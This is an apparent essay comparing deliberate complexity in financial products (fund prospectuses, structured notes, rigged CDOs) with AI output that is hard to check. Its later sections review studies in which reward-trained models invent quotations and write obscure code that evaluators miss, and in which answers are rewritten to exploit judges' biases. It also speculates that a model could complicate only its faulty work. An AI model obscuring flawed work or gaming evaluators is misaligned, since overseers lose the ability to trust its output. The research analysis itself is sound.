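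Anagol and Kim discuss a laboratory experiment by James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian in which participants divided money among S&P 500 index funds. Their payment depended only on how their portfolio performed, so the funds' service had no value to them. Most still failed to choose the cheapest fund. Giving them a summary of the fees did not help much, which suggests that finding the fees was not the only difficulty. Some participants may not have realized that fees were the one thing worth comparing.

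Better service can justify a higher fee, but it doesn't seem to justify taking 60 words to say what another company says in 14. The wordiness could come from neglect, since managers who don't bother to cut costs may not bother to edit their prospectuses either. deHaan and colleagues think deliberate complexity is more likely, because better writing would cost little for a fund of this size and a complicated fee structure probably takes more work to run than a simple one. They concede that they can't rule out neglect. Their reasoning seems stronger for the fee structures than for the prose, because someone had to design five share classes, while a bad paragraph can stay in a prospectus for years just because nobody rewrites it.

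Even if the complexity benefits the companies, their managers may not have planned it. deHaan and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that profitable practices can spread through experiment and imitation without anyone understanding why they work. A company might copy a successful rival's prospectus, including its long sentences. Training can similarly favor tangled code by reinforcing whatever earned a reward.

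The index funds that deHaan and colleagues studied have unusually little to explain, so complex writing is harder to interpret outside them. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that managers sometimes use complex reports to obscure bad results and sometimes to give investors more information. They find that complexity does not simply rise as a company's performance gets worse.

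### An experiment in choosing complexity

A fund company sets its fees, wording and marketing together, so we cannot tell from its documents how much it earns from complexity alone. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) isolated the effect of complexity in a laboratory game. One participant, the sender, learns a secret number between 1 and 10, and another, the receiver, guesses it. The receiver earns more the closer her guess is to the secret number. The sender earns more the higher the receiver guesses, whatever the secret number is.

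The sender has to report the number truthfully but can decide how complex to make the report. For example, he can report a 3 as "3" or as a long string of positive and negative numbers that add up to 3. The receiver has a limited time to work out the number.

This setup excludes two of the three reasons why work can be hard to check. The complexity is not inherent, because the sender could report everything in a single number. Neglect is also unlikely, since a plain report takes the sender no more effort than a complicated one. The sender cannot lie or leave anything out, so the receiver always has all the information she needs, like an evaluator who has the whole program.

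Senders chose complex reports more than half the time. It paid, because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing them.

Senders would have some of the advantage even if receivers only made careless addition errors. A receiver who gets the sum wrong can only guess too high when the secret number is 1, which benefits the sender, and too low when it is 10, which hurts the sender. Senders with low numbers therefore have reason to make mistakes more likely, while those with high numbers have reason to prevent them. Similarly, when an overseer decides whether to approve a program, a mistake about a faulty one can only help its producer.

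This advantage should disappear if receivers are suspicious of complexity. Suppose senders with numbers from 1 to 5 complicate their reports and the others do not. The numbers in the complicated reports then average 3. A receiver who runs out of time and draws no conclusion from the complexity might guess 5 or 6, the middle of the whole range, which would be about 2.5 too high on average. If she guessed 3 instead, senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to report plainly, and the advantage of complexity would unravel just as the advantage of silence does.

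Jin and colleagues consider two reasons why receivers may not reason this way. Receivers may be naive about why senders choose complexity, and so fail to treat it as bad news. Or they may be overconfident about their arithmetic. An overconfident receiver might know that complicated reports tend to hide low numbers, but not allow for that because she thinks she has found the answer.

The two mistakes probably call for different remedies. Explaining the senders' incentives could help a naive receiver. An overconfident receiver would need to learn how often she is wrong, which requires someone to tell her the right answers. Evaluators of AI output may also lack this feedback. If an evaluator approves a faulty program and never learns of the fault, she has no reason to trust her judgment less next time.

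Even with feedback, people may learn to distrust complicated reports more slowly than they learn to distrust silence. In some laboratory games where a sender can only disclose a number or withhold it, receivers become more skeptical with experience, and senders sometimes move toward full disclosure. Silence is easy to recognize, so a receiver who keeps overestimating silent senders' numbers can connect her mistakes to their silence. After misreading a complicated report, she may blame the arithmetic or herself rather than the sender who chose to make it difficult.

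The senders in this game know the secret number, so they can complicate only the reports that would hurt them. A language model may not know which of its programs are wrong. If it doesn't, it would have to complicate all of them, and would lose some approvals for correct programs as a result. If it does, it could complicate only the faulty ones and gain approvals without that loss.

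## Do sellers of complex investments earn more from them?

Banks seem to earn more from structured products with more complicated payoff formulas. It is less clear that the extra earnings come from buyers' confusion, because the clauses that complicate a formula also let the bank advertise a higher return.

### Eight percent a year, on conditions

Crédit Agricole sold a three-year product called Fixeo in France in 2010. Its payoff depended on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. A household that put in €10,000 faced four possible outcomes:

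| Index compared with its starting level | Payment |
|---|---|
| At or above it after 18 months | €11,200, and the product ends |
| Below it after 18 months, at or above it after three years | €12,400 |
| Below it on both dates, but by no more than 40% after three years | €10,000 |
| Below it on both dates, and by more than 40% after three years | €10,000 less the fall in the index |

The first two outcomes both return 8% a year before compounding. This is the headline rate, the return in the best case, so the household would get no more even if the index doubled. If the index fell 40% by the end, the household would get its €10,000 back, but if it fell 41%, the household would get €5,900.

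To judge whether Fixeo was worth buying, a household had to estimate how likely each outcome was. Suppose the chances, in the order of the table, are 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, and the index falls by half on average in the last case. The average payment is then €10,340. If the last outcome instead has a 15% chance and the third a 25% chance, the average is €10,090, which removes most of the expected gain. A household could understand every clause and still not know which of these estimates was more accurate.

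### Counting features and scenarios

Célérier and Vallée analyzed 53,541 products that banks issued in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, worth an estimated €1.45 trillion. A data company had described every payoff formula in consistent English, so a program could compare them. The program searched for phrases that mark particular features and counted them. It also counted words such as "if" and "otherwise", which usually introduce another scenario.

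Fixeo has three features and four scenarios. It can end early, it pays a fixed amount if the index holds up, and it exposes the buyer to a large fall in the index. Unigarant, a German product from 2002, has one feature and one scenario. It returned the buyer's money after five and a half years, plus half of any rise in the index.

These counts are crude, because counting features ignores differences in how hard they are to understand, and counting scenarios misses the difficulty of a formula that averages the index over many dates, as Jayanne 4's did. But the two counts and the length of the description tend to rise together, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.7. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity grew by more than 15% over the period, even though a few countries had begun to restrict such products by 2010.

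To estimate what the banks earned on each product, Célérier and Vallée simulated how the index might move, using market prices of options, and worked out what it would cost the bank to cover its promise to the buyer. The markup was the price minus this cost. They did this for only 141 products, 102 from July 2009 and a random sample of 39 from October 2010. All depended on the Euro Stoxx 50, so differences in markup had to come from the formulas, not the shares behind them.

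The average markup was 0.76% a year, or 3.8% over five years, and banks did not disclose it. Each additional feature was associated with an annual markup 0.34 percentage points higher, or about €170 on a five-year investment of €10,000. Because there were so few products, the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.57 points. Disclosed fees showed no significant relationship with complexity, so the extra profit came from the part of the price that customers could not see.

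Buyers of complex products also did worse. Among 5,282 products that had matured, each additional feature was associated with an annual return 0.40 percentage points lower in the regression results (the figure in the text of the 2016 paper is 0.58). These products returned an average of 2% a year before disclosed fees, 1.7 percentage points less than a risk-free investment of the same length. Many of them were outstanding during the 2008 crash. Célérier and Vallée compared products issued in the same year for the same term and accounted for whether the buyer could lose everything, but complex products may have been more exposed to the crash in other ways.

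They also found that savings banks, whose customers are mostly rural and low- to middle-income, sold products with 0.24 more features than commercial banks did. They take this as a sign that banks sell the most complex products to the customers least able to understand them. However, private banks, which serve wealthy clients, also sold products with 0.20 more features than commercial banks did, so selling to inexperienced customers cannot be the whole explanation.

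### What brings in the extra profit?

Over these years, five-year interest rates averaged about 3.7%, while products that paid a fixed coupon had an average headline rate of 8.2%. A bank cannot afford to pay 8.2% unconditionally, but it can offer that rate if it pays only when the index holds up, or if the household bears the loss when the index falls a long way. Each condition adds a feature to the formula. Across the 26,352 coupon products, an additional feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher.

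On this account, banks want to advertise a high return, and the formula becomes complicated because they have to recover the money elsewhere. The abstract of the published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Célérier and Vallée, 2017), calls complexity "a by-product" of catering to investors who want high returns. The 2016 working paper, which supplies the figures above, made the stronger claim that banks use complexity strategically. The published abstract still reports that more complex products appear more profitable, but it does not mention savings banks.

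Interest-rate data provide some support for the catering account. When the benchmark rate fell by one percentage point, headline rates fell by only about a third of a point, and products became riskier and more complex. Asriyan and colleagues would also predict this, because buyers with worse alternatives are less strict about what they accept. The older view, that complex products help households share risk, fits less well, because households would have to want more complicated risks whenever interest rates were low, and customers of savings banks would have to want especially complicated ones.

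Célérier and Vallée's estimates cannot show whether complexity raises the markup apart from the headline rate it makes possible. Célérier and Vallée related the markup to the headline rate, the number of features and the risk of total loss in separate calculations, but products with high headline rates also tend to have more features and a risk of total loss. Products that exposed the buyer to a total loss had markups 0.78 percentage points higher, more than twice the difference for one additional feature. Some of the higher markup on complex products could therefore come from selling risk that buyers underestimate.

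The complexity may have started as a way to finance the headline rate, but the bank still gains if the complexity keeps a household from working out what it is giving up for a chance at 8%. A household that understood this would find 8% less attractive.

Vokata (2023), in *Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs*, comes closer to isolating the effect of design. She examines fine-print conditions that banks add to raise the advertised return, a practice she calls "enhancement". Suppose a product returns the buyer's money in full unless the share it depends on is more than 30% down on the final day. The bank can change "on the final day" to "on any day". If the share falls 32% in the fourth month and ends 15% down, a buyer of the first version gets all her money back, while a buyer of the second loses 15% of it. The second version costs the bank less, so the bank can advertise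 a higher rate.

Enhancing products with extra conditions raised headline returns by 11 percentage points on average but did not raise the returns buyers actually received. The cost to banks of adding these conditions changes frequently with the markets, and Vokata used those changes to separate the effect of the conditions from other reasons a product might sell. Demand responded strongly to enhancement, which makes it hard to argue that buyers merely put up with the conditions, although presumably the higher headline return attracted them rather than the conditions themselves.

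Banks have sold these products in the United States too. According to an earlier paper by Vokata, in the years after interest rates fell in 2008, banks sold US households more than $100 billion of products that advertised yields averaging 12% and carried a largely undisclosed fee.

Complex investments can be heavily overpriced. Henderson and Pearson (2011), in *The dark side of financial innovation*, analyzed 64 issues of one popular product and estimated that buyers locked in returns at least 8% a year below those of a portfolio of shares and bonds with the same risk. Under the most reasonable assumptions about the shares, the average expected return was below zero, so buyers could have expected to do better by holding cash. All 64 issues were of the same kind, so the study shows that a complex product was overpriced but does not compare it with simpler ones.

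### Some buyers gain

A product with a large markup can still leave a household better off if the household would otherwise have done something worse with its money. Célérier and Vallée, with Laurent Calvet and Paolo Sodini, found such a benefit in Sweden. Products that guaranteed the buyer's capital led households that had avoided risk to put more of their savings into the stock market, where expected returns are higher than on a deposit. The guarantee makes the product's formula more complex, but these households had reason to want it.

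De Genaro and colleagues studied Brazilian structured products and found that complex ones returned less on average, as in Europe, but that investors with more experience of financial markets earned higher returns than others, including on complex products. Independent brokers seemed to protect buyers by vetting the complex products of weaker issuers. In India, however, brokers appear to have steered clients toward funds with high fees, so an expert intermediary helps buyers only if it has some reason to side with them.

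### Complicated deals and bad loans

The market for structured products sold to households is small compared with the market for securitized debt. In a securitization, a bank pools loans such as mortgages and sells claims on the payments. Most buyers are institutions with analysts and computers, so they should be harder to confuse than households.

Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov studied securities backed by American home mortgages and found that those from more complex deals defaulted more often and returned less, although investors had not demanded higher yields for holding them. Craig Furfine found that commercial mortgages in more complex deals also performed worse. These findings are correlations, and some of the complexity may have been unavoidable. Célérier and Vallée point out that a bank whose loans differ greatly in risk may need complicated securities to distribute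 that risk.

Investors could in principle have examined those deals more carefully. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) argues that for some securities this would not be enough. Buyers might be unable to tell a fair portfolio from a rigged one even if they had full disclosure of how the securities were put together, the right model of the risks, and the fastest computers available.

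The argument depends on the fact that some things are much easier to make than to take apart. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product takes longer, and for numbers with a thousand digits no known method on an ordinary computer would finish in any reasonable time. A seller could in theory write a contract whose payoff depended on the factors of such a number. Nobody would buy it, of course. Arora and colleagues show that a similar imbalance can occur in securities much closer to those that banks really sell. (Researchers who study debates between AI systems worry about flaws hidden in much the same way.)

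### Why pooling is supposed to help

They start with a reason to think that securitization protects buyers. A bank usually knows better than buyers which of its loans are bad. Economists call these bad loans lemons. Buyers who fear lemons offer a low price, so banks with good loans may refuse to sell.

A shorter account by Arora and colleagues, also titled *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, uses the example of 100 mortgages that each pay either $1 million or nothing. If each has a 10% chance of default, together they are worth $90 million. The bank can sell a senior claim to the first $80 million they pay and keep the rest, called the junior claim. Securities built this way are called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. If defaults are independent, the senior buyer has less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money, because more than 20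 mortgages would have to default.

Now suppose the bank knows that the true default rate is 15%. The whole pool is worth $5 million less than a buyer would think, but the senior claim is worth only about $150,000 less, so a buyer of the senior claim would overpay by little. The shorter account puts the chance that the senior claim still pays in full at about 99.9%, but that figure is for a 10% default rate. At 15%, the chance is about 93%. Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a bank can also signal the quality of its loans through the size of the junior claim it keeps.

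DeMarzo's result is about a bank that puts all its loans into one CDO. A large bank sells many CDOs, so it also has to decide which loans go into each one.

### How to rig a portfolio

In Arora and colleagues' simplest model, loans come in classes, such as mortgages in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a bad class defaults, and each loan in the other classes has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are bad, while buyers know only roughly how many are bad. Each security is backed by loans from many classes and pays a fixed sum unless too many of those loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

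Suppose there are 1,000 securities with 10,000 loans each, and each security pays unless more than 5,250 of its loans default. The 10 million loans come from 100,000 classes, and 1% of the classes are bad. If the bank spreads the bad loans evenly, each security gets 100 of them. About 5,050 of its loans will default, give or take 50. Any given security therefore has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing to pay, and probably none of the 1,000 will fail.

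The bank can instead pick 50 securities and put 700 bad loans in each. About 5,350 of the loans in each security will then default, and about 49 of the 50 securities will fail. The bank has added no bad loans to the portfolio, and 93% of the loans even in the rigged securities are ordinary. The bank gains because it keeps whatever the loans bring in beyond what the securities pay out.

This works because random variation in the number of defaults largely cancels out in a large pool. Its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of loans, so a small share of loans that are certain to default can push a security over its threshold. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which a small bloc that always votes the same way can decide the result if everyone else votes at random.

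### Why a buyer might not find out

Buyers can see which classes each security draws on. We can draw this as a network, with a dot for each class and each security, and a line wherever a security contains a loan from a class. A rigged portfolio has a set of classes and a set of securities with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call this a planted dense subgraph, and Arora and colleagues call it a "boobytrap".

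A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of classes for a dense patch of this kind. She would not need to know which classes are bad, because such a patch would almost never arise by chance. But the number of ways to choose 1,000 classes out of 100,000 has more than 2,400 digits.

She may not need to check them all. In the example above, two ordinary securities share about 1,000 classes, while two rigged ones share about 1,360 because they draw on the same bad classes. Chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 100, so a program that compared the securities in pairs would detect the rigging immediately. To hide it, the bank needs many more bad classes, so that rigged securities seldom share them.

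Arora and colleagues state roughly how faint the trap has to be. Let $M$ be the number of securities, $D$ the number of loans in each, and $N$ the number of classes. The bank rigs $m$ securities by giving each of them about $d$ loans from a group of $n$ bad classes. Among other conditions, they require that

$$\left(\frac{m d^2}{n}\right)^2 \ll \frac{M D^2}{N}.$$

In the example, the left side is about 600 million and the right side is 1 million, so the trap is far from meeting the condition. Two standard detection methods miss a trap that does meet it. One counts small loops in the network, and the other, semidefinite programming, computes an upper limit on how dense any patch could be.

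The densest subgraph assumption is that, for traps of the right size, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a rigged portfolio from a random one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the network. This is a stronger claim than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, so proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish it.

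Nobody has proved the assumption, but it has held up reasonably well. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) reviews results showing that semidefinite methods fall short on planted dense subgraphs and that, for some sizes, the problem is at least as hard as finding a planted clique. A clique is a group of dots that are all connected to one another. Despite decades of work, no known efficient algorithm can find a clique hidden in a random network of $n$ dots when the clique has far fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ dots, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026).

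### How much could a seller gain?

The answer depends heavily on the kind of security. Suppose that bad classes would cost a buyer $100 if she bought all the loans directly, that there are four times as many classes as securities, and that each security contains 10,000 loans. Ignoring constants, Arora and colleagues' formulas give these costs:

| Type of security | Random pools | Rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
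| Pays all or nothing | $4 | $200 |
| CDO with senior and junior claims | $0.04 | $2 |

With all-or-nothing securities, rigging can cost the buyer more than the bad loans would, because a few extra defaults cancel the whole payment. With an ordinary CDO, the buyer loses only the amount by which defaults exceed the threshold. Rigging makes her loss 50 times as large, but she is still much safer than if she had bought the loans directly. Arora and colleagues reply that real securities can behave more like the all-or-nothing kind than they appear to, since even a small loss can bring a downgrade, lawsuits and a collapse in price. The danger also grows when banks build CDOs out of other CDOs, and a rigged all-or-nothing version of these can lose nearly all its value.

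Buyers who know they can't detect rigging may refuse to pay more for unrigged securities, which hurts honest sellers. Arora and colleagues calculate the loss to a seller who values a dollar of loans at 90 cents in cash, as a share of what the portfolio would be worth if all its classes were good. With an average number of bad classes, the seller loses about 6.2% by selling the loans without securitizing them and about 2.3% by selling all-or-nothing securities to buyers who can check them. If buyers can't check them, the loss is about 8.5%, hardly better than the 9% from not selling at all.

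There is no direct evidence that any bank has done this. Arora and colleagues concede that their analysis applies to very large portfolios and is difficult to match with the numbers used in practice. They also concede that it would be hard to test on historical data, because there is no public record of firms' trades. Even a crude trap might have passed the rating agencies, which assessed CDOs with fairly simple simulations that did not look for dense patches. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund that was betting against a CDO called Abacus help select bad mortgages for it. The buyers, who lost almost $1 billion, did not know how the mortgages had been selected because this was kept secret, not because it was hard to compute.

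A firm with more computing power might have an advantage over the firm it trades with even when nobody has rigged anything. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* studies options whose value depends on other options. Even small cases can take roughly $10^{18}$ to $10^{24}$ steps to price.

### Securities that are not worth rigging

To punish sellers who rig their portfolios, a contract could impose a large fine if anyone ever finds a dense patch, including after the loans have defaulted, when finding one is easier. In the simplest model, the bad classes are then obvious because all their loans have failed. But if good and bad classes have overlapping default rates, the dense patch may stay hidden even then, though Arora and colleagues prove this only under further assumptions. A fine could also hit an innocent seller, because the many practical constraints on a bank's choice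 of loans might produce a dense patch the bank does not know about. Buyers who regretted a purchase would then have a reason to search for one.

Alternatively, a public authority could supply random numbers that decide which loan goes into which security, so that the bank can't arrange the loans to its own advantage. This has the same practical constraints, because a bank often can't assign its loans entirely at random.

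The most promising idea is to change the security. Sellers can rig the payoff with a small group of bad loans because it depends on the total number of defaults, which such a group can shift. Arora and colleagues suggest payoffs that would take many more bad loans to shift, so that any trap large enough to be profitable would also be large enough to find. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) gives a construction based on expander graphs, which are networks whose connections are spread so evenly that they contain no unusually dense patches. If sellers have to build their securities in this form, it makes little difference where they put the bad loans. The buyer then only has to check that the seller used the required form, which she can do without knowing which loans are bad.

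## Do models trained on human approval become harder to check?

Researchers can choose a language model's reward and judge what the model then produces, whereas nobody can retrain a bank under a different pay scheme to see whether its products become simpler. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) trained models on scores meant to resemble human approval and paid people to check the results. The evaluators missed more errors after the training. However, the experiment gives less evidence than it first appears to on whether the reward itself favored work that is hard to check.

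### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the question-answering task, the model got a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python solutions to competition-style problems, which had an average of 34 tests each.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged arguments. They had three minutes for each one, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. A correct verdict earned $3 instead of $1.50 for an argument and up to $9 for a program. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's work on 250 problems from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it.

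For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude score correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

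| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the other question-answering reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

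In the programming results, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed about the same, nearly all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs, and evaluators must have accepted correct programs about as often as before. In the approval model, complexity hurts the producer when overseers reject more of its sound work, but here that loss was close to zero.

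The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten became less accurate. With so few people, the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### What the evaluators missed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one answer and then endorsing the other. After training, its arguments defended one answer consistently and supported it better, often with invented evidence. In one case the model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Arguments like this are simple and, if anything, easier to follow than the earlier ones. They mislead because the reader has no time to check the quotations.

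The programs did become harder to read. Wrong programs contained fewer helper functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one small job, and had higher cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a line of customers. The earlier program checked the bills of the two previous customers even when there were none, and evaluators spotted the mistake at once. The later program had no such obvious mistake, so evaluators wrote five tests, all of which it passed even though it was wrong.

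Wen and colleagues think the two changes worked together. Evaluators who could not follow a program tested it instead, and the model had learned to pass simple tests.

They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on theirs. One possible reason is that their model did not distinguish its wrong programs from its right ones. If so, it could not have made its code more tangled specifically when the program was wrong.

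### Could the model have answered honestly?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The worst bugs affect question answering. During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story they were about. It had no way to distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

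The model in training was hardly better off, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and GPT-4o's answer was no in about 88% of cases. On most questions, then, the model could only guess and make its guess sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

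They then made three changes and trained again with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered instead of afterward. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%, the level of guessing.

A further run used the shortened stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed low, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern may depend on the particular model or prompts even when most of the story is missing.

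Chandna and colleagues published a reply from Wen and colleagues alongside the critique. Wen and colleagues point out that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They say hiding the story from the reward model was a deliberate choice, meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They accept that the reward was flawed by design, but stress that nobody prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people.

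This defense works better for the reward model than for the model in training. Overseers often cannot check a source, although the evaluators in the study could look up a quotation in the passage and the reward model could not. But a producer that cannot read the source has no honest way to earn approval, so we can learn little from its behavior about producers that do have one.

The critique is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they cannot say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A model could raise its accuracy to 70% while the other 30% of its answers became harder to recognize as wrong. They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the original training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained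 most of the effect in programming.

### Nobody read the code during training

Both sides overlook that the reward in the programming experiment came from running two tests. No person or model read the programs during training, so a tangled program received the same reward as a clear one that gave the same results. Training can favor tangled code if a reader misses more flaws in it, but without a reader, a reward for unreadability cannot explain why the model learned to write unreadable code.

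One explanation for why the code got worse is neglect. The model first learned by imitating reference solutions, and once it was rewarded only for passing tests, nothing preserved whatever clarity it had picked up from them.

The length limit may have contributed, as Chandna and colleagues suggest. A program longer than 384 tokens was cut off and probably failed, which favored compact code, and helper functions add length. The weak tests could also have encouraged code full of special cases, each of which adds a branch. A program can pass two easy tests by handling easy cases one at a time, without solving the general problem.

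On any of these accounts, the tangled code was a by-product. It may still have helped the model later, when people judged its programs and could not follow them. Wen and colleagues stopped after one round of training, but if they had used those people's judgments as the reward for another round, it could have started to reward obscure code.

In the question-answering half of the study, the reward did come from a model that read what it scored. But the arguments it favored became more fluent, not more obscure, and the missing stories make these results hard to interpret. Overall, the experiment is decent evidence that training against weak checks can lead people to approve more wrong work. For evidence that obscurity itself earns reward, we have to look at how people and models score work they read.

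### Do judges like complex-looking work?

Answer length is the oldest example. In a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues, a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes produced longer, lower-quality answers.

Developers have since tried to remove this preference for longer answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to grade-school math problems, then padded the right answers from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually chose the right answer once it was padded. Several newer ones became more likely to choose the short wrong answer. A model trained against the newer ones would tend to be rewarded for brevity even when a full explanation would help.

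Jargon is closer to what we usually mean by obscurity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, length or vagueness. For example, the plain version of one answer was that exercise helps to keep blood pressure and weight healthy, while the jargon version used the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

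The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs and favored jargon much more strongly than people did. Averaged over the five features studied, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with human approval and +0.36 with approval by a strong reward model.

The reward models' preference for jargon seems to have grown from a small imbalance in the training data. Among 2,500 examples, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people preferred that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was better in other ways. The reward models apparently learned from this slight imbalance to favor jargon in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained them on extra pairs in which the jargon-heavy answer lost. This cut their disagreement with people over jargon by 17 percentage points and left their overall benchmark scores almost unchanged.

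A model trained against an uncorrected reward model could earn more reward by using jargon, even though people mildly dislike it. This incentive for complexity is fairly easy to notice because anyone who reads the output will see the jargon.

Readers have to open a cited source to find out whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' votes on answers from AI models that can search the web. Citations that supported a claim raised an answer's chances of being preferred, with a weight of 0.29 in the statistical model, and irrelevant citations raised them almost as much, with a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on these votes would do little to reward relevant citations over irrelevant ones.

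Researchers seem to be more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for answer length and content. Answers that cited a wider range of sources did slightly better. But when an answer's lead in total citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning dropped by 3.5 percentage points. The two platforms also differ in their questions and the models they compare, so the voters' expertise may not be the whole explanation.

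Hou and colleagues also gave the same comparisons to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. A lead of one standard deviation in the variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 8 percentage points with the AI judges, but by only about 2 with the researchers. The AI judges disagreed about the number of citations, so an optimizer would have to learn a different style for each one. One judge, which its developers had trained to judge answers, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two others showed no preference about the number of citations but strongly favored longer answers.

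A confident tone also earns reward. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. Given the same wrong answer with and without the hedge, all five reward models favored the version without it. When the right answer contained the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedges help overseers decide where to look for mistakes, so training that removes hedges makes the remaining mistakes harder to find, even if the answers are no more complex.

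### Does elaboration hide mistakes?

A judge that likes jargon is not necessarily worse at finding errors in it. Bharadwaj and colleagues kept the substance of each pair as similar as they could, so their experiment measures which style judges prefer. Lai, Ou and colleagues (*BiasScope*, 2026) come closer to measuring how well errors can be hidden from a judge. They started with pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. An AI then rewrote only the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected weakness of the judge, keeping the answer's conclusion the same as far as possible.

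One of the judges, the small model Qwen3-8B, chose the wrong answer about 37% of the time before any rewriting. This is how often it did so afterward:

| Change to the wrong answer | Judge chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Appeal to stereotypes | 37.5% |
| Greater length | 43.5% |
| More explanation | 45.1% |
| More elaboration | 46.8% |

Rewriting alone does not seem to cause the increase, since the appeal to stereotypes made almost no difference. Lai and colleagues also built a deliberately hard test set from rewritten answers. Three of the five strong judges they tested on it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one, although the rewritten answers were only 8.4% longer on average.

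Their method labels each weakness, and the labels for three small judges include "complexity bias". But one of those judges, Mistral 7B, was also given a "simplification bias". An AI wrote these labels after reading the judges' explanations of their own mistakes, so they are weak evidence about what swayed the verdicts.

The experiment also leaves half of the approval model untested. Lai and colleagues elaborated only the wrong answers, so their results don't show whether elaboration would also make judges reject right answers.

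Better judges are harder to sway. Lai and colleagues found 48 biases in the smallest of three related models, 27 in the middle one and 19 in the largest. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that superficial features such as length have less effect on judges that reason before giving a verdict.

But developers do not always use the best judge available. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested a new kind of judge that returns only a probability for each answer and costs 37 times less than current language models. They changed features that should not affect a verdict, for instance by adding padding or a fake citation. The cheap judges were more biased than language models from 2026. Emotional tone affected them most. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical cheap judge's accuracy from 99% to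 42%.

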